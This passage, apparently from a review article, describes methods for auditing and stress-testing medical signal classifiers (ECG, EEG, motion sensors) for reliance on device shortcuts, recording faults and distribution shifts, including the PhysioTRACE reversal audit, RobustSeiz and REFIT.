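| Weight of each ECG | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |

Before and after the reversal, half of the weighted ECGs come from ill people and half from each device. Only the pairing changes.

Suppose 75 percent of ill people and 25 percent of healthy people show a certain sign in the ECG, whichever device recorded them. The control classifier uses only this sign, and its AUROC is 0.75 with either pairing of device and diagnosis. The exposed classifier gives one point for the sign and one point for device B. Its AUROC is 0.87 with the original pairing and 0.46 when the pairing is reversed. The exposed classifier would therefore score higher in an ordinary test, which keeps the original pairing.

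The audit summarizes this as excess vulnerability:

G = (E_kept − E_reversed) − (C_kept − C_reversed)

E is the exposed classifier's AUROC and C is the control's AUROC. In the example, G = (0.87 − 0.46) − (0.75 − 0.75) = 0.41.

The control matters because a reversal can also change the score of a classifier that ignores the device. For example, if the ill people on device A have milder disease, giving them more weight makes the task harder for any model. The method also needs some records for every combination of health status and device, because reweighting cannot replace a missing group, such as healthy people on device B. Large weights also reduce precision, so the 200 reweighted ECGs carry about as much information as 62 equally weighted ones.

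### A shortcut planted in EEG recordings

Mussabayeva and colleagues first tested the audit on a case where they knew the answer. An EEG channel measures the voltage between an electrode and a reference, and software can recompute a recording with a different reference. They made three versions of each recording, referenced to the average of all electrodes, the electrode at the top of the head, or the two ears. The brain activity and the diagnosis (normal or abnormal) were the same in all three.

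They then planted a shortcut by using one chosen reference for 60 percent of the exposed classifier's abnormal training examples, instead of the one third expected by chance. They repeated this for each reference and with ten networks, five from each of two training methods. The table gives the average AUROC on 185 held-out recordings.

| Network trained on | Classifier | Pairing kept | No pairing | Pairing reversed |
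|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | Exposed | 0.825 | 0.732 | 0.628 |
| Diagnosis only | Control | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| Diagnosis and signal reconstruction | Exposed | 0.836 | 0.732 | 0.611 |
| Diagnosis and signal reconstruction | Control | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.774 |

The exposed classifiers lost 0.20 and 0.22 when the pairing was reversed, and the controls lost nothing. The effect also appears in single recordings. One exposed classifier gave a normal recording a 76 percent probability of being abnormal with the average reference, but less than 20 percent with either of the other two references. The control's estimates for the same recording ranged from 32 to 36 percent across the three references.

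The next step removes the part of the list that carries the reference. The researchers calculate how the numbers shift, on average, when only the reference changes. For a single direction of shift v, the removal is

h′ = h − [v · (h − m)] v

where m is the average list and v has length one, after a rescaling that gives every direction the same spread. If v is (0, 1) and m is (0, 0.5), the list (1.2, 0.9) becomes (1.2, 0.5). Every other recording also gets 0.5 as its second number, so that number no longer says anything about the reference. With three references, the researchers remove two directions.

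Removing part of a model's information could lower G just by making the classifier worse. The audit therefore accepts a removal only if it reduces G by more than every random removal of the same size and keeps the loss of AUROC on ordinary data within a limit set in advance. For EEG, the limit was 0.02, and the whole 95 percent interval for the loss had to fall within it.

The EEG removal passed both checks, as G fell to within 0.003 of zero for every network, while random removals hardly changed it. Average AUROC changed by less than 0.002 with either the reference used in training or a different one, so neither test could have revealed the shortcut. The experiment is good evidence that the audit can find a known shortcut, but it doesn't show how often real EEG models have shortcuts. The researchers also split the data by recording, so they can't rule out that the same patient appears on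 both sides of the split.

### Three verdicts on ECG devices

Mussabayeva and colleagues studied a naturally occurring link between device and diagnosis in 8,888 ECGs from PTB-XL, recorded on two devices at one site. About 82 percent of the ECGs from one device were normal, compared with 29 percent from the other. They audited classifiers built on two foundation models, ECGFounder and CLEF-Small, using five splits by patient. They also audited ECGFounder on ECGs from two devices at another site, where device and diagnosis were almost unrelated.

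| | ECGFounder | ECGFounder, unrelated pair | CLEF-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| G before removal | 0.023 | 0.00007 | 0.060 |
| G after removal | 0.002 | not needed | 0.022 |
| Change in ordinary AUROC | −0.004 | not needed | −0.039 |
| Verdict | uses the pairing, removal accepted | no reliance found | uses the pairing, removal refused |

The ECGFounder classifier's AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.878 under reversal, but its control also fell, from 0.936 to 0.895. Subtracting the control's drop reduces the loss attributed to the shortcut from 0.065 to 0.024. The result for the unrelated pair shows that the verdict applies to a classifier and its training data, not to the foundation model alone.

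Removing one direction from CLEF-Small reduced G by 63 percent, more than any of 100 random removals did. But it also lowered AUROC by 0.039, well over the limit of 0.01 for ECGs. Afterward, both classifiers did better with the reversed pairing than with the original one, which suggests that the removal took out signs of disease as well as signs of the device. Removing everything a probe could detect would have made this model worse.

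How easily a probe could read the device from a model again did not match how much the classifier depended on it. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe told the devices apart with an AUROC of 0.96 for ECGFounder and 0.90 for CLEF-Small, but the CLEF-Small classifier depended more on the device.

In these data, the device also varies with the recording year, the staff's routine and the kind of patient. A classifier that received only age, sex and recording year, without the ECG, had a G of 0.061, as high as CLEF-Small's. When the researchers kept only recordings from 1990 to 1999, G was 0.014 for ECGFounder and 0.050 for CLEF-Small. In the 3,147 ECGs whose labels a person had checked, G was 0.002 and 0.006 respectively, below the 0.01 that the researchers had set as the smallest meaningful effect. This evidence is limited because one combination of device and diagnosis had only seven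 ECGs in that subset. Still, unchecked labels, which may themselves differ by device, could have caused part of the reliance.

### Added noise and missing channels

Most stress tests simply damage the test recordings and measure how much accuracy the model loses. In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) tested four seizure detectors on EEG recordings with 36 kinds of damage, including power-line hum, lost electrodes, different filters and the slow signal drift that a drying electrode causes. They altered the recordings before the detectors' own filters were applied, as would happen in a hospital.

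In one case, poor electrode contact cut the share of seizures detected from 57 to 6 percent. This kind of failure is easy to miss because the detector stops raising alarms instead of raising false ones. Other changes delayed detection by up to 62 seconds. Some detectors can estimate their certainty by repeating the calculation with random parts of the network switched off and checking whether the results agree. Certainty fell in only a quarter of the failures. When noise stopped a detector from raising alarms, the repeated results agreed more because all of them were "no seizure".

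Accuracy on clean recordings did not predict which detectors would keep their performance when recording conditions changed. A small drop in F1 can also be misleading, since a detector that scores 0.08 on clean data can't lose more than 0.08. Mohammadi and Zarei therefore compare each drop with the detector's clean score.

The way researchers simulate a fault affects the result. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) tested EEG foundation models with added noise and missing channels. With noise about three times as strong as the signal, BrainOmni lost 6.3 points of balanced accuracy on average, while the other models lost 11.9 to 20.1. With each channel replaced by zeros half of the time, BrainOmni lost the most, 12.8 points, but it lost only 2.4 when the researchers left out the same channels instead. The loss came mostly from the zeros rather than from having fewer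 electrodes, much as Coppola and colleagues found for ECG leads.

Simulated noise may also behave differently from real noise. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated and real bad weather in street scenes from cameras. Average performance on the two correlated strongly, though results differed between kinds of corruption. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to drying electrodes, and a similar comparison for EEG would need recordings from good and bad electrode contacts.

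Swapping the two arm electrodes is easier to simulate accurately because it changes the ECG leads in a known way. In *Mixed Signals* (2026), the swap lowered one network's average AUROC from 0.917 to 0.766, and the network classified 99 percent of the normal ECGs as abnormal. The researchers asked three language models to repair the network by editing its weights. The best repair reached an average AUROC of 0.870, slightly below the 0.882 achieved with a textbook check for swapped electrodes.

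### Simulated changes of hospital and patients

Researchers can also change which patients are in the data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) used eICU records to predict death in hospital, with the US South as the test region. Because ordinary models transferred well between regions, the researchers created shifts by selectively sampling patients.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) used the same idea to check a method that divides a drop in performance among possible causes. The researchers reduced the number of older patients in the Midwest training data and tested the model in the South. The method attributed 29.5 percent of the drop to age. When they trained a new model on data with more balanced ages, the drop shrank by 36.6 percent. This confirms that age mattered, but its true share is unknown, so the 29.5 percent figure remains unchecked.

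A simulation can also cover an event that is missing from the records. *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* (2026) describes a simulated emergency department used to test predictions of how long patients stay when many casualties arrive at once. In 1,000 runs under normal conditions, the simulated range of stays contained the real stay for 79 percent of patients. This is a reasonable check of the simulation for ordinary days, but it can't show that the simulated staff behave like real staff during a disaster.

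*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), an early benchmark of this kind for time series, built the reversal into artificial signals, each with a low-frequency and a high-frequency peak. The high-frequency peak matched the label 75 percent of the time in all the data. The low-frequency peak matched it 80 or 90 percent of the time in training but only 10 percent in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way was right 9.8 percent of the time in the test, so its predictions matched the low-frequency peak almost completely. Special training methods did no better unless the researchers used test data to choose the methods' settings.

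The benchmark also includes real shifts, on which the losses were smaller. Sleep-staging accuracy was 62.8 percent on an EEG machine not used in training, where an estimated 75.1 percent was attainable. For new age groups, the figures were 67.3 and 72.5 percent. The artificial test shows clearly which feature the model used but gives little evidence of how common such shortcuts are. The real tests show a realistic loss, but patients recorded on another machine may differ in other ways too.

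### Correcting a moved sensor without labels

Some changes only rearrange the information in a recording, so software can undo them. A motion sensor measures acceleration along three axes with an accelerometer and rotation with a gyroscope. If someone puts a strap sensor back on upside down, it records the same movement on different axes. *REFIT* (Tang, 2026) corrects this before the signal reaches a model that recognizes activities such as walking.

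A box-shaped sensor can sit on a strap in 24 ways, with any of six faces against the body and four turns for each. REFIT tries each correction Q and compares the user's recent signals with the training data. It adds up the mismatch in average acceleration and the mismatches in how the axes vary together, for the accelerometer and for the gyroscope. The first of these is

‖Q m′ − m‖² / ‖m‖²

where m is the average acceleration in training and m′ is the user's. Gravity dominates both. If m is (0, 9.8, 0) and m′ is (0, −9.8, 0), the mismatch is 4 without a correction and 0 after the sensor is turned the right way up. Four of the 24 orientations bring it to 0, and the other two mismatches help choose among them. The method then updates the model's scaling to the new user's data. No step requires anyone to label what the user was doing.

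In the REALDISP dataset, participants reattached three of their nine sensors themselves. For 15 people not used in training, accuracy was 54.7 percent without correction and 95.5 percent with REFIT. Updating only the scaling gave 80.8 percent, so turned axes caused much of the remaining loss. Moving a sensor to the opposite side of the body mirrors the signal. Correcting for this mirroring raised average accuracy across five datasets from 44.2 to 70.5 percent, compared with 75.1 percent for the best correction chosen with labels. None of these datasets recorded the same people before and after a sensor switched sides, so Tang used the sensors that held-out people wore on the opposite side.

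When the kind of change is unknown, REFIT also tries corrections for swapped channels, reversed signs, and changes of scale or zero level. In 75 percent of test cases, it identified the right kind of change or correctly made no correction because the sensor had not moved, compared with 46 percent for a method guided by the model's confidence.

REFIT's final step estimates whether the correction worked. It sets a confidence threshold on labeled training data so that the share of windows above it equals the model's accuracy, then uses the share of the new user's windows above that threshold as an estimate of accuracy for that user. After correction, this estimate separated successful repairs from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.686 before correction. The estimate is most useful when someone moves a sensor to another part of the body, such as from the arm to the leg. REFIT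 repaired only 1.4 percent of those cases, because the movement is different there. A simple rule based on the estimate would keep the correction in 4.6 percent of them and otherwise prompt the user to put the sensor back.

The user's data must cover several activities. In one dataset, 256 windows drawn from the whole recording gave an accuracy of 85.1 percent, but 256 consecutive windows gave only 50.1 percent. A similar problem could arise if a patient became ill and lay in bed for days, because the direction of gravity at the chest would change even though the sensor hadn't moved on the body. A correction might then hide a change that a doctor would want to see.

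### Conditions that nobody recorded

An audit can reverse the pairing of device and diagnosis only if the dataset records which device was used. Mussabayeva and colleagues list what a dataset should record, including the device model, electrode positions, reference, filters, sampling rate, contact quality and site. Few of these fields appear in an ordinary hospital chart. Stress tests don't need such records, but they cover only the conditions someone thought to simulate. They usually simulate one condition at a time, so they can miss the effect of combinations such as cold hands and dark skin.

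*Mixed Signals* describes a way to search for recording faults without a list of candidates. The researchers planted one of three artifacts (mains hum, a calibration pulse or a filter) in training ECGs, so that networks learned to use it as a sign of a heart attack. Two of the three language models, Opus and GLM, identified all three artifacts without being told what was wrong. After the repairs, the score for detecting heart attacks in new ECGs rose from 0.67–0.69 to 0.83–0.86 in nearly every case. These were simple faults planted one at a time, so the result doesn't show that the same search would find a subtle mixture of age, ward and machine.

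*A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance* (2026) tests models by flattening the smooth background that remains in a signal's frequency spectrum when the rhythms are set aside. Accuracy dropped in six of seven audits of EEG foundation models that separate normal from abnormal recordings, but hardly at all when the task was to recognize imagined movements. The background can change with age, medication and disease, so the audit doesn't settle whether a model that relies on it is using a confounder, a real sign of illness or both.

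The same uncertainty would affect an audit of the OpenMHC data, which include the model of each phone and watch. Reversing the pairing of watch and diagnosis could show that a diabetes classifier depends on the watch model, but not whether it had learned the sensor's characteristics or the habits of people who keep an old watch. So far, PhysioTRACE covers only models that predict diagnoses and other categories, so a model that estimates blood pressure or forecasts glucose would need a new version of the test.
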